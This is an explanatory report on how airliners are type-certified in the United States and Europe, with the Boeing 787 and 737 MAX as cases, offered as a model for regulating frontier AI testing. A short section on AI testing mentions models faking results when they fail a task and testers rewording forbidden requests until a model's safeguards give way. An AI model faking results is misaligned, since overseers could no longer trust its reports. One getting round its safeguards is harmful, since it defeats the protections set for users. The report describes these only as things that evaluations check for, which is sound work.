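# Aircraft type certification as a model for testing AI: who tests, who reviews and who pays

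## What an aircraft type certificate is

A type certificate is a public authority's approval of an aircraft's design. A new model of airliner needs one before it can carry passengers. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company that asks for the certificate, normally the manufacturer, is called the applicant.

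The applicant for an aircraft type certificate, rather than the aviation authority, does most of the testing. The US statute on type certificates, *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, requires the FAA to "make, or require the applicant to make" whatever tests it considers necessary. The FAA chose to require applicants to do the testing. Its procedural rules, published in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, require each applicant to carry out all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, including flight tests. The FAA may also run any test of its own.

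It does use that right. Before the FAA approved the Boeing 787, a wide-body airliner, in 2011, six test aircraft flew more than 4,645 hours, and FAA crews flew about a quarter of them, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011), a reprint of the agency's announcement. But the FAA's flights mostly check work that the applicant has already done. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order that governs its certification staff, requires each applicant test to succeed before an FAA crew flies to validate the result, though for certain tests the two may fly together. FAA technical experts also spent more than 200,000 hours on the 787's type certification. The roughly 1,160 hours that FAA crews flew are a small part of that, even with several people aboard each flight, so most of the agency's effort evidently went into something other than flying.

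One goal of the US rules, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), is that each safety-critical system should fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone cannot demonstrate this, because logging a billion hours would take some 215,000 test programmes as long as the 787's. The evidence has to come largely from analysis of the design and tests of its parts, with inspection and maintenance to keep the aircraft in the condition the analysis assumes. The aircraft's designers are best placed to do this analysis and testing. That is a large part of why the applicant produces the evidence, and also why outsiders find it hard to check.

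### The design, the factory and the single aircraft

"Certified" can mean three different things when people use it of an airliner, and the 787 went through all three.

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and a production certificate approves a manufacturer to build aircraft to that design. On 26 August 2011, the head of the FAA, Randy Babbitt, presented both certificates for the 787 at Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington. He gave the type certificate to the 787's chief pilot and its chief project engineer, and the production certificate to the vice president in charge of final assembly (Boeing, 2011).

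The type certificate covers the design. In law, the "type design" consists of the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that give the structure its strength, the limits that maintenance crews must observe, and enough other data to judge later aircraft of the same type against the original. The certificate also includes the operating limitations and a record of the regulations that the design meets. It has no fixed expiry date, though the FAA can suspend or revoke it. When a manufacturer substantially alters an approved design, it can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX-7, which the FAA (2026) approved in August. The manufacturer must apply for a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again.

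The production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to keep making copies of the approved design. FAA inspectors had reviewed Boeing's quality system, tooling, process controls, inspection methods and procedures for controlling suppliers. Babbitt handed over an amended version of Production Certificate 700, which Boeing already held and the FAA now extended to the 787. Suppliers fall under the same certificate. If a supplier's quality control slips, the FAA takes action against the certificate holder rather than the supplier, according to the National Research Council. This gave Boeing a lot of responsibility for the 787, whose parts came from companies around the world.

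Besides these two documents, each 787 needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a safe condition. No one may lawfully operate a civil aircraft in the United States without one. A manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. For years, designated Boeing employees inspected the aircraft and issued the certificates themselves, under FAA oversight.

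The 787 also shows why each aircraft is checked separately from the design. Nine years after the design was approved, the FAA halted deliveries because of production problems, and in May 2021 deliveries stopped again. New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported that regulators had found flaws in the finished aircraft, such as unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels. The approved drawings did not call for those gaps. In 2022 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 and began issuing them itself.

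The FAA returned the work of issuing certificates to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, the two issued certificates for some 787s and 737 MAXs in alternating weeks, which let the agency roughly compare its delegate with its own inspectors. The FAA (2026) reported that findings on production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been allowed to issue certificates for all aircraft of both models.

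This report is mainly about the type certificate, the stage at which somebody has to decide whether a new kind of machine is safe enough to sell. Proposals for AI borrow this stage more often than any other.

### Showing and finding

In aircraft certification, a *showing* of compliance is the applicant's evidence that the design meets a rule. A *finding* of compliance is the authority's official decision that the evidence is sufficient.

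For a rule that cabin material must resist fire, the applicant makes the showing by writing a test plan, setting fire to samples, measuring what happens and reporting the result. An FAA engineer may approve the plan beforehand and may watch the test, but the finding comes only when someone with official authority accepts the report. An applicant seeking to certify an airliner repeats this for every rule that applies to the aircraft, following a sequence of steps that it and the FAA agree on in advance.

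The eCFR requires the applicant to show that the design complies with all applicable requirements, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and sign a statement certifying compliance. The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors make up for any shortfall by providing an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, because the rules are written with earlier aircraft in mind and a new design could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous. An applicant that meets these conditions is entitled to a certificate, and the FAA is not supposed to consider whether the aircraft is needed.

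In its order on type certification, the FAA asks for evidence that will convince it of "the overwhelming likelihood of the claim", which is a high standard but a matter of judgement. Under the same order, the FAA may leave any piece of the applicant's data unreviewed, as long as it keeps the power to review it at any time. Unless the order specifies otherwise, an authorised delegate can do whatever an FAA employee can do, including make findings, and many such delegates work for the applicant. So when the FAA "finds" that a design complies, it takes responsibility for the decision, but possibly no government employee has read a given report supporting it.

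The US Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1984, when it ruled in a pair of cases that people could not sue the government for negligent certification. The Court held that the manufacturer and the operator have the duty to make an aircraft conform to the rules, while the FAA polices compliance and has a legal duty "to promote safety in air transportation, not to ensure it". It also treated the amount of checking as a policy choice that the agency has to make within the limits of its staff and money. The National Research Council concluded that the depth of oversight depends largely on what Congress appropriates each year. A finding of compliance can therefore reflect more scrutiny at some times than at others, even if the wording of the certificate stays the same.

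### A century of certificates

The American system began with the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA's account of its origins, industry leaders had pushed for the law because they believed aviation would never reach its commercial potential without federal action. The Department of Commerce issued the first regulations that December and awarded Type Certificate No. 1 on 29 March 1927 to the Buhl Airster, an open-cockpit biplane. The department had begun delegating work a month earlier, when it named 57 doctors, its first designees, to examine pilots on its behalf.

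Congress rebuilt the system twice, first with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created a Civil Aeronautics Authority. According to the FAA's own history, the approach of jet airliners and a series of midair collisions then led to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which repealed the two earlier acts and set up what is now the FAA. Europe's national authorities worked together in a loose association until 2002. According to EASA's *20th Anniversary*, a regulation that year replaced this arrangement with a single agency, which was fully operational a year later.

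Aircraft cross borders, so countries also had to decide how far to trust one another's paperwork. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper South Africa submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, quotes the clause. This rule lets a foreign airliner land, but authorities approve foreign designs under separate agreements with each other. The FAA (1982) explained in a circular that these agreements are meant to spare manufacturers from repeating their certification tests and analysis for every country they sell to.

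To recognise a foreign certificate, the importing authority "validates" the design by establishing compliance with its own standards, relying on the work of the authority that certified the aircraft first. EASA issued a type certificate for the 787 on the same day as the FAA, and EASA (2011) stated that Boeing had demonstrated compliance with EASA's own certification basis, the set of rules fixed for that project. This reliance avoids a great deal of duplicated testing, but it also means that a weak finding by one authority can affect approvals in other countries.

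### Frontier models and what it means to test one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write, translate, program and answer questions about chemistry, and with suitable software can carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. The developer is the company that trains the model, and it corresponds to the applicant in aviation.

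Developers train a model by adjusting a vast number of numerical values inside a neural network, first until it predicts text well and then until it does well at tasks they set. Engineers choose the data and the method, but they do not design the model's behaviour part by part, as an aircraft engineer designs a wing. Nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by examining those values, so developers learn a good deal about their own product by trying it out.

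Testing a frontier model mostly means giving it tasks and questions and scoring its responses. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a protected computer network or guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Others examine conduct, such as whether a model that cannot finish a task reports the failure or fakes the result. Testers also attack the safeguards, repeatedly rewording a forbidden request to see whether the model eventually complies. The developer runs most of these tests and publishes a selection of the results, and outside bodies run some as well. The tests usually produce a score or a description of what the model did, and somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough for release.

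In the summer of 2026 the heads of AI companies proposed regulators for frontier models, some like aviation's and some like finance's. If governments adopt the aviation version, a company will have to show that its model meets the requirements, and the authority will decide whether it does. Governments will also have to settle how closely the authority checks the company's evidence.

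## How an airliner is certified in the United States

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 on 28 March 2003 and received it eight years and five months later. The 787 went through the same procedure as any new American airliner, which is set out in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations. Part 25 contains the safety standards for "transport category" aeroplanes, which include nearly all airliners. The 787 is a useful example because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed much of the paperwork on the aircraft's fuselage and wings and published the results in *Aviation Safety* (2011).

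### Fixing the rules

The company begins by briefing the FAA on its planned aircraft, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Under the rules in the eCFR, the formal application consists only of a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever basic data the company has so far. The FAA then assigns a project manager and works out how many staff it will need.

The application matters mostly because, with some exceptions, the design has to meet the rules in force on the day the company applies. This spares its engineers from having to revise the design whenever the rules change. But an application for a transport aircraft lasts only five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start. A company that takes longer has to meet the rules in force on a later date, no more than five years before it gets its certificate. Boeing originally planned to deliver the first 787s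 in 2008, and GAO found that it asked the FAA to extend the application four times.

Next, the FAA convenes a board to settle the certification basis, which is mostly Part 25 plus standards for noise and emissions. Features that Part 25 does not properly cover are harder to settle. For example, about half of the 787's weight, excluding the engines, is composite material such as carbon fibre set in epoxy, but Part 25 grew out of experience with aluminium.

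When the existing rules don't adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA writes a *special condition*, an extra rule for that one design that must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The 787 needed 15 of them, five for the composite fuselage and wings. One of the five dealt with debris from burst tyres, which can puncture a fuel tank in the wing. The existing standard required only the tank's access panels to resist this debris, because long service had shown that aluminium wing skin resisted it well. Composite wings had no such record, so the FAA required Boeing to show that debris of a specified size and speed would not cause a hazardous leak from the tanks.

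Another special condition required Boeing to show that people would be about as likely to survive a crash in a 787 as in earlier airliners of similar size, at descent speeds of up to 30 feet (9 metres) per second. The aluminium airliners already in service set the standard, so nobody had to decide afresh how survivable a crash should be. This method depends on having earlier aircraft with a long record that people find acceptable.

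To write a special condition, FAA engineers first describe the problem in an "issue paper" and circulate it among the agency's specialists. They then send it to the company, which replies with its position and the tests or analysis it proposes. The FAA publishes a draft for public comment, answers the comments and issues the final text. GAO concluded that the FAA had followed this procedure for all five composite conditions, though that does not show that the conditions were strict enough. The FAA and Boeing had tentatively agreed on how Boeing would comply before each draft went out for comment, and the FAA changed none of the five afterwards.

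A special condition can also give the company another way to comply. The last of the five concerned lightning igniting vapour in the fuel tanks. The FAA had concluded that makers of both metal and composite aircraft might find its ordinary standard impractical, so it let Boeing identify the features that could not practically meet the standard and show instead that those features were extremely unlikely to ignite a tank. This condition took effect on 23 December 2010, a year after the 787 first flew and eight months before it was approved. The certification basis, which is supposed to be settled first, was therefore still changing quite late in the process.

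The company can also petition for an exemption by arguing that it would serve the public interest without harming safety. Or it can ask the FAA to accept a different method from the one in the rule as equivalent if that method reaches the required level of safety, as Boeing did once for the composite structure.

### Plans, parts and test flights

Once the company knows the rules, it drafts certification plans. A plan matches each rule with a means of compliance, which may be a test, an analysis, an inspection or a simulation. The FAA examines whether the method is technically sound and settles what result will count as a pass. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide what a test was meant to show after running it. The 787's structure alone had 13 plans, which required Boeing to submit 904 separate items, such as test plans and reports, for FAA approval. FAA staff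 also decide at this stage which findings they will make themselves and which they will delegate.

The company then starts building and testing. Before a test can count, someone has to confirm that the tested part matches the drawings, because testing a stronger bracket doesn't show whether the weaker one installed on airliners is strong enough. The company checks the materials, parts and assembly and signs a statement of conformity for whatever it presents to the FAA. An FAA inspector or a delegate can then inspect the article for conformity. The company may not change the article between its own check and the official test unless the FAA authorises it.

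A prototype makes its test flights under an *experimental certificate*, because it has no approved design to match yet and so cannot get the standard airworthiness certificate. The FAA issues this special airworthiness certificate for limited purposes, one of which is showing compliance with the rules. The company tells the FAA what the flights are for, roughly how many it plans and where it will make them. The aircraft may not carry passengers or cargo for payment. It must keep to an assigned area until the company has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics, and it must normally stay away from densely populated places. Under the eCFR, the company must also provide for the test crew's emergency escape and the use of parachutes. These rules let the company test an unproven aircraft while exposing few people besides the crew to danger.

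The 787 first flew on 15 December 2009, but its certification flight tests did not begin until April 2010. Before those tests, a company must show that the structure complies, finish the necessary ground tests and give the FAA a report of its own flight results, signed by its test pilot. The FAA then issues a *type inspection authorization*, which clears the aircraft for official inspections and flights. If the company's pilot is unwilling to fly a required test, testing stops until the company corrects the problem. Testing also stops if the aircraft turns out to break a rule in a way that would make further flights unduly dangerous or their data meaningless.

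Towards the end of certification, the aircraft flies for at least 150 hours to check that everything works reliably. The minimum is 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type new to service, as the 787 did.

For each item in the certification plans, an FAA engineer or a delegate reviews the company's evidence and accepts it or sends it back. FAA staff record the results of the official inspections and flights in a type inspection report. The company completes the flight manual and signs a statement that the design complies. A final board confirms that no items remain open, and the FAA issues the certificate. The agency then has a complete record of what the company had to prove and who accepted each proof, although its own engineers have read only some of the proofs.

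### Who acts for the FAA

The FAA could hardly have read them all, because the 200,000 hours that its experts spent on the 787 equal roughly a dozen people working full time for the whole eight years. Certifying the 777, Boeing's previous all-new airliner, took four years, 6,500 Boeing employees, nine aircraft and 4,900 test flights. The 777 figures come from *Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes*, a presentation by staff of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The presentation also put the FAA's technical staff at 250, so even if all of them had worked on the 777, there would have been 26 Boeing employees for each.

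US law lets the FAA delegate work to qualified private people. In the older form of delegation, the FAA appoints individuals, such as designated engineering representatives. These are engineers, often employed by the manufacturer, who review and approve certain kinds of technical data on the FAA's behalf. In 1998 the National Research Council noted that manufacturers' representatives approved most minor design changes.

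The newer form is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and Boeing has held since 2009. The FAA authorises a company to set up a unit whose members, mostly the company's own employees, make findings for the FAA. Under the original rules, the company chose the members, while the FAA approved the unit's procedures and supervised it as a whole. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Congress passed a law that has required the FAA since 2022 to approve each new member of a unit at an aircraft manufacturer. The company must give members enough authority to do the work and protect them from interference, but this safeguard failed at Boeing.

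The FAA cannot delegate some of its work. A special condition is a rule, even though it applies to only one design, and the National Research Council pointed out that the agency has no legal power to delegate rulemaking. The FAA also issues the type certificate itself. It has more freedom to delegate individual findings, and its staff consider how novel the feature is, how much harm a mistake could do and how experienced the delegate is. The FAA's *A Blueprint for AIR Transformation* (2017), a plan for its certification service, put more weight on the company's record. The better a company performed, the less the FAA would involve itself in particular approvals and the more it would supervise the company's systems for design and production.

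Government auditors have reported that designees perform more than 90 per cent of certification activities. That figure counts a routine approval the same as a judgement about a new flight-control system, so it does not show how much of the difficult judgement the agency has handed over.

One argument for delegation is that the people designing a new composite wing are likely to understand it best. An agency that wanted its own specialists in every such subject would struggle to recruit them and keep them busy between projects. Another argument, made in the FAA's 2017 blueprint, is that the industry was growing and shrinking much faster than the agency could. Delegation also frees FAA engineers to concentrate on the most critical questions.

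This is a good argument for delegating routine work, but it is weaker for a feature that is both new and dangerous. The company's experts may know the most about such a feature, but their employer also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

Delegation can also extend to the manufacturer's suppliers. The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team's *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014) found that the FAA could delegate its required inspections to Boeing's ODA or to designees at a supplier. Boeing also sometimes delegated its own internal inspections to suppliers. The team judged that inspection delegation had worked well overall, but found that some suppliers did not follow industry standards for training and testing the inspectors who did Boeing's internal checks.

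In Europe, EASA organises the same division of labour differently. A company that wants a type certificate for a large aeroplane must normally hold a *design organisation approval*. To get one, it must show that it has competent staff and a controlled way of working. Engineers who did not produce a piece of evidence must check it before the company declares that the design complies. These engineers do not act for EASA. The agency decides its "level of involvement" in each part of the project based on how novel and complex the part is, how well the company has performed and how serious an undetected mistake would be. Where it chooses not to get involved, it accepts the company's declaration without further checks.

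An American delegate makes an official finding, while a European engineer in the same job signs the company's own claim. For many documents the practical result is the same, because nobody outside the company reads them. The European arrangement arguably makes this clearer. When EASA validated the American approval of the 787, it raised some points of its own about the composite structure and in some cases relied on the FAA to oversee Boeing's compliance, according to GAO.

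### One failure in a billion hours

The most demanding thing a company has to prove is that a catastrophic failure will be extremely improbable, which in numbers means about one in a billion flight hours. The limit goes back to Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular, explains how British officials arrived at it in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Accidents of that kind should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. To check a design against this total, engineers would have had to add up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure, which the officials considered impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal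 share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit applies to each catastrophic *failure condition*. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produces it. Less severe conditions are allowed to happen more often. One that could seriously injure or kill a few people can occur about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that significantly reduces safety margins can occur about once in 100,000 flight hours.

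Officials chose the figure of 100 for convenience. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would be three times as dangerous as they intended. The FAA's circular also accepts a calculated result up to three times the limit, and it warns that the numbers are not targets for the accident rate. The agency keeps the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a reasonable justification, but it rests more on the record of later airliners than on the original calculation.

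With narrow exceptions, the design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the company calculates that failure to be. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion does not make the design compliant.

Suppose a company tried to prove by flying that it had met the limit. If a failure has probability *p* in any one hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So after *n* hours with no failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, the company would need to fly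 three billion hours without a failure.

Boeing had orders for about 800 of its 787s in 2011. If airlines flew all of them for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would take more than 900 years to reach three billion hours. Even if a given failure never occurred in the 4,645 hours of the 787's test programme, those hours could only have shown that it happened less than about once in 1,500 hours. The 300 hours of reliability flying could have shown only that it happened less than once in 100 hours. Flight tests are good at revealing how an aircraft handles and exposing frequent faults, but not at ruling out rare ones.

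The proof therefore rests on analysis of the design, with tests to confirm the effects of particular failures. Engineers list each system's functions, work out what would happen to the aircraft if each one failed or malfunctioned, and classify the results by severity. For the serious cases, they use a *failure modes and effects analysis* to trace the consequences of a component's failure up through the system, and a *fault tree* to work back from a catastrophe to every combination of faults that could cause it. They then use the components' failure rates to calculate the probability of the catastrophe.

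Engineers can calculate the probability of a rare catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the independent failures that would cause it. Suppose an airliner has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well below the limit. Component tests and service records can establish the failure rate of each system on its own.

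Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If both sets of pipes run past the same wheel, one burst tyre could cut them both. The FAA's circular therefore describes separate studies of equipment that shares a space, of outside events such as fire or bird strikes, and of common causes such as the same manufacturing mistake in two supposedly separate parts.

Hidden failures also invalidate the calculation. Suppose the second hydraulic system is a backup that can fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the last check will on average have been 500 hours ago, and the chance that the backup has already failed when the crew needs it is about one in 200. The chance of losing both systems rises to one in 20 million per hour, fifty times the limit, even though neither component has become less reliable, so the safety case must include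 inspection intervals.

The FAA was slow to make this a general rule. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its revision of the Part 25 rules, acknowledged that the previous rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one other failure could cause a catastrophe. The revised rules limit that risk and make the necessary inspections mandatory. They also respond to safety recommendations the NTSB made about rudder systems in 1999. An advisory group had finished its work on common criteria in 2010. In the meantime, the FAA dealt with some gaps one aircraft at a time, through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety.

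Design mistakes are harder to quantify than the wear on a pump, which engineers can measure as a rate. An error in a specification or in software is either there or not, and it may be in all the backup copies too. For complex electronic systems, applicants therefore use *development assurance*, a controlled process in which they check that the requirements are right, that the design implements them and that the finished system matches. The process gives more confidence that someone has found and corrected the errors, but it does not produce a failure rate. It also requires people to be able to specify in advance what each part should do, so neural networks fit it badly.

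Four accident investigations that the NTSB concluded between 1999 and 2004 each raised questions about how the FAA had determined compliance, according to the NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006). NTSB staff had considered a statistical study of 55 certification-related accidents from 1962 to 2001, but the records of the certification issues were missing, so it is hard to say how often a weak approval has contributed to a crash.

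### After the certificate

Nobody can fly three billion hours beforehand, so airline service provides the large amount of evidence needed to check the assumptions in the analysis, and the system is built to collect it. In 1998 the National Research Council reported that the FAA's certification service gave higher priority to the safety of aircraft already flying than to the certification of new ones.

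The holder of a type certificate must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred, with some extra time at weekends and on holidays. The list in the eCFR includes fires caused by system failures, engine failures, serious structural defects and the complete loss of more than one electrical generating system. The holder must also report defects that could lead to such events. The 24 hours start only when the company determines that there is a reportable problem, so the FAA still depends on the company's alertness and good faith. Airlines and pilots also report problems.

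If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*. The directive is binding and may require operators to modify the aircraft by a certain date, carry out special inspections or observe new limits in flight. It usually refers to instructions that the manufacturer has already written. The FAA can also issue the directive first and tell the manufacturer to devise the repair, as it has done a few times with reluctant companies. It has issued some directives before investigators had agreed on the cause of an accident, partly to restore public confidence. Most other countries require their own operators to do the same work.

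When no repair exists, the FAA can ground the aircraft by revoking their airworthiness certificates. The 787's lithium-ion batteries began to fail in January 2013, little more than a year after the aircraft entered service, and the fleet stayed grounded for three months (24/7 Wall St., *Boeing 787-8 Gets Safety OK From FAA*, 2014).

The batteries had gone through the full certification procedure, including a special condition written for them. Boeing had estimated the chance of a battery giving off smoke at less than one in 10 million flight hours. Deborah Hersman, then head of the NTSB, pointed out that two had failed when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the odds against two such events so early would have been about 20,000 to one. A short period of airline service had revealed that the calculation evidently left out something about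 how these batteries fail, which years of certification work had missed.

The FAA and Boeing then set up a joint team to review the 787's design and manufacture. The team concluded that the aircraft met its intended level of safety and that the faults it found were typical of a new model. Seven of the team's 13 members worked for Boeing, and the batteries were not on its list of systems to study in detail.

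The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team found a problem with the access doors on the fuel tanks, the same panels that the old tyre-debris rule covered. Some positions on the wing need an impact-resistant door, and Boeing's original design made it physically impossible to fit the weaker kind there. During later improvements to the doors, a poorly managed design change removed that feature, and the two kinds became interchangeable.

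## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of delegated review

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that the FAA approved in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers whose job was to oversee it did not know this until after the first crash.

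Several public bodies then examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The most technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities under Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB. The harshest is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The Secretary of Transportation also ordered an audit nine days after the second crash, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal auditor, reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which suggests that the process itself may have been flawed.

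### A 1967 design with new engines

The MAX is the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas (2019) reported in the New York Times article *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* that Boeing was months behind Airbus and racing to finish a more fuel-efficient 737. Boeing put larger engines on the existing model, the 737 Next Generation (NG), and applied in 2012 to amend the original type certificate.

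Amending a certificate saves work because the *changed product rule* lets the applicant keep the old standards for parts of the aircraft that are neither changed nor affected by the changes. Changed and affected parts must in principle meet the latest standards, but the applicant can keep an older standard for an affected part if meeting the new one would be impractical or would add little to safety. The MAX's certification basis therefore mixed rules from 1967, from the year of the application and from various years in between, with exceptions to about 40 regulations.

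One of the exceptions was to the modern standard for cockpit alerts. Boeing argued that a different alerting system would confuse pilots used to the older 737 NG. This assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that nobody at the FAA had doubted that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate focuses on large structural changes. It leaves out changes to software and to pilots' tasks, and the MAX had both.

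The rule also affected what Boeing analysed. The sensors that gave MCAS false readings were the same as on the NG, and no change to the aircraft affected them, so the rule did not require anyone to re-examine them. But MCAS now depended on them, and the rule had no category for an unchanged part that affects a new one.

### MCAS and the four seconds

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time.

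Boeing added MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling rules in sharp turns at high speed. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and change how heavy the control column felt. At first it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the plane handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. According to Kitroeff and colleagues, the new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time it activated.

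Boeing's engineers analysed the safety of the third version of the MCAS software requirements, Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing saw no need for a new analysis because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

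The existing analysis classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as *hazardous*, one step below catastrophic. A hazardous failure may have a single cause if it is expected no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing could hardly have relied on one sensor if it had classed the activation as catastrophic, because the rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

Boeing made even this limit easier to meet. It assumed that the aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in the conditions where an unwanted activation would be hazardous, and multiplied that by the chance of a malfunction:

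1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

Under this calculation, MCAS could malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still pass. The review team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice. In both crashes, the problems began within minutes of a routine take-off.

The hazard class in turn depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed a pilot would need four seconds to respond correctly to a malfunction, one to notice it and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over 1 degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

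The four seconds allowed for the pilot to react hardly mattered for the original MCAS, because the software would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees and stopped in just over two seconds, whatever the pilot did. The enlarged version could run for more than nine seconds and move the stabiliser more than twice as far as Boeing had assumed. The pilot's reaction time had become the main safeguard, but Boeing did not redo the analysis.

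The software could also activate again after the pilot had corrected for it. Boeing reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would put the aircraft back in balance each time.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure, and traced the three-second part to guidance from 1968. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. A pilot on an ordinary flight, with several alarms going off at once, would presumably take even longer.

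### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the stabiliser had moved or that the crew had used the switches.

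Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next day as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. They lost control 13 minutes after take-off, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later found that photographs the mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft.

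The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November but did not ground the MAX. The directive referred pilots to existing emergency procedures, according to a briefing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). It did not explain MCAS, and Kitroeff and colleagues report that an FAA manager had told engineers at the last minute to remove the only mention of the system.

On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

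Three of the four pilots in the two crashes were experienced on the 737, though some observers blamed the pilots. The captain and first officer of the Lion Air flight each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500 hours, and his first officer had 207.

The emergency procedure was also harder than it sounds. After cutting the power, the crew has to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser is out of position. A delay could therefore make the procedure much harder to carry out. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel when the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried it.

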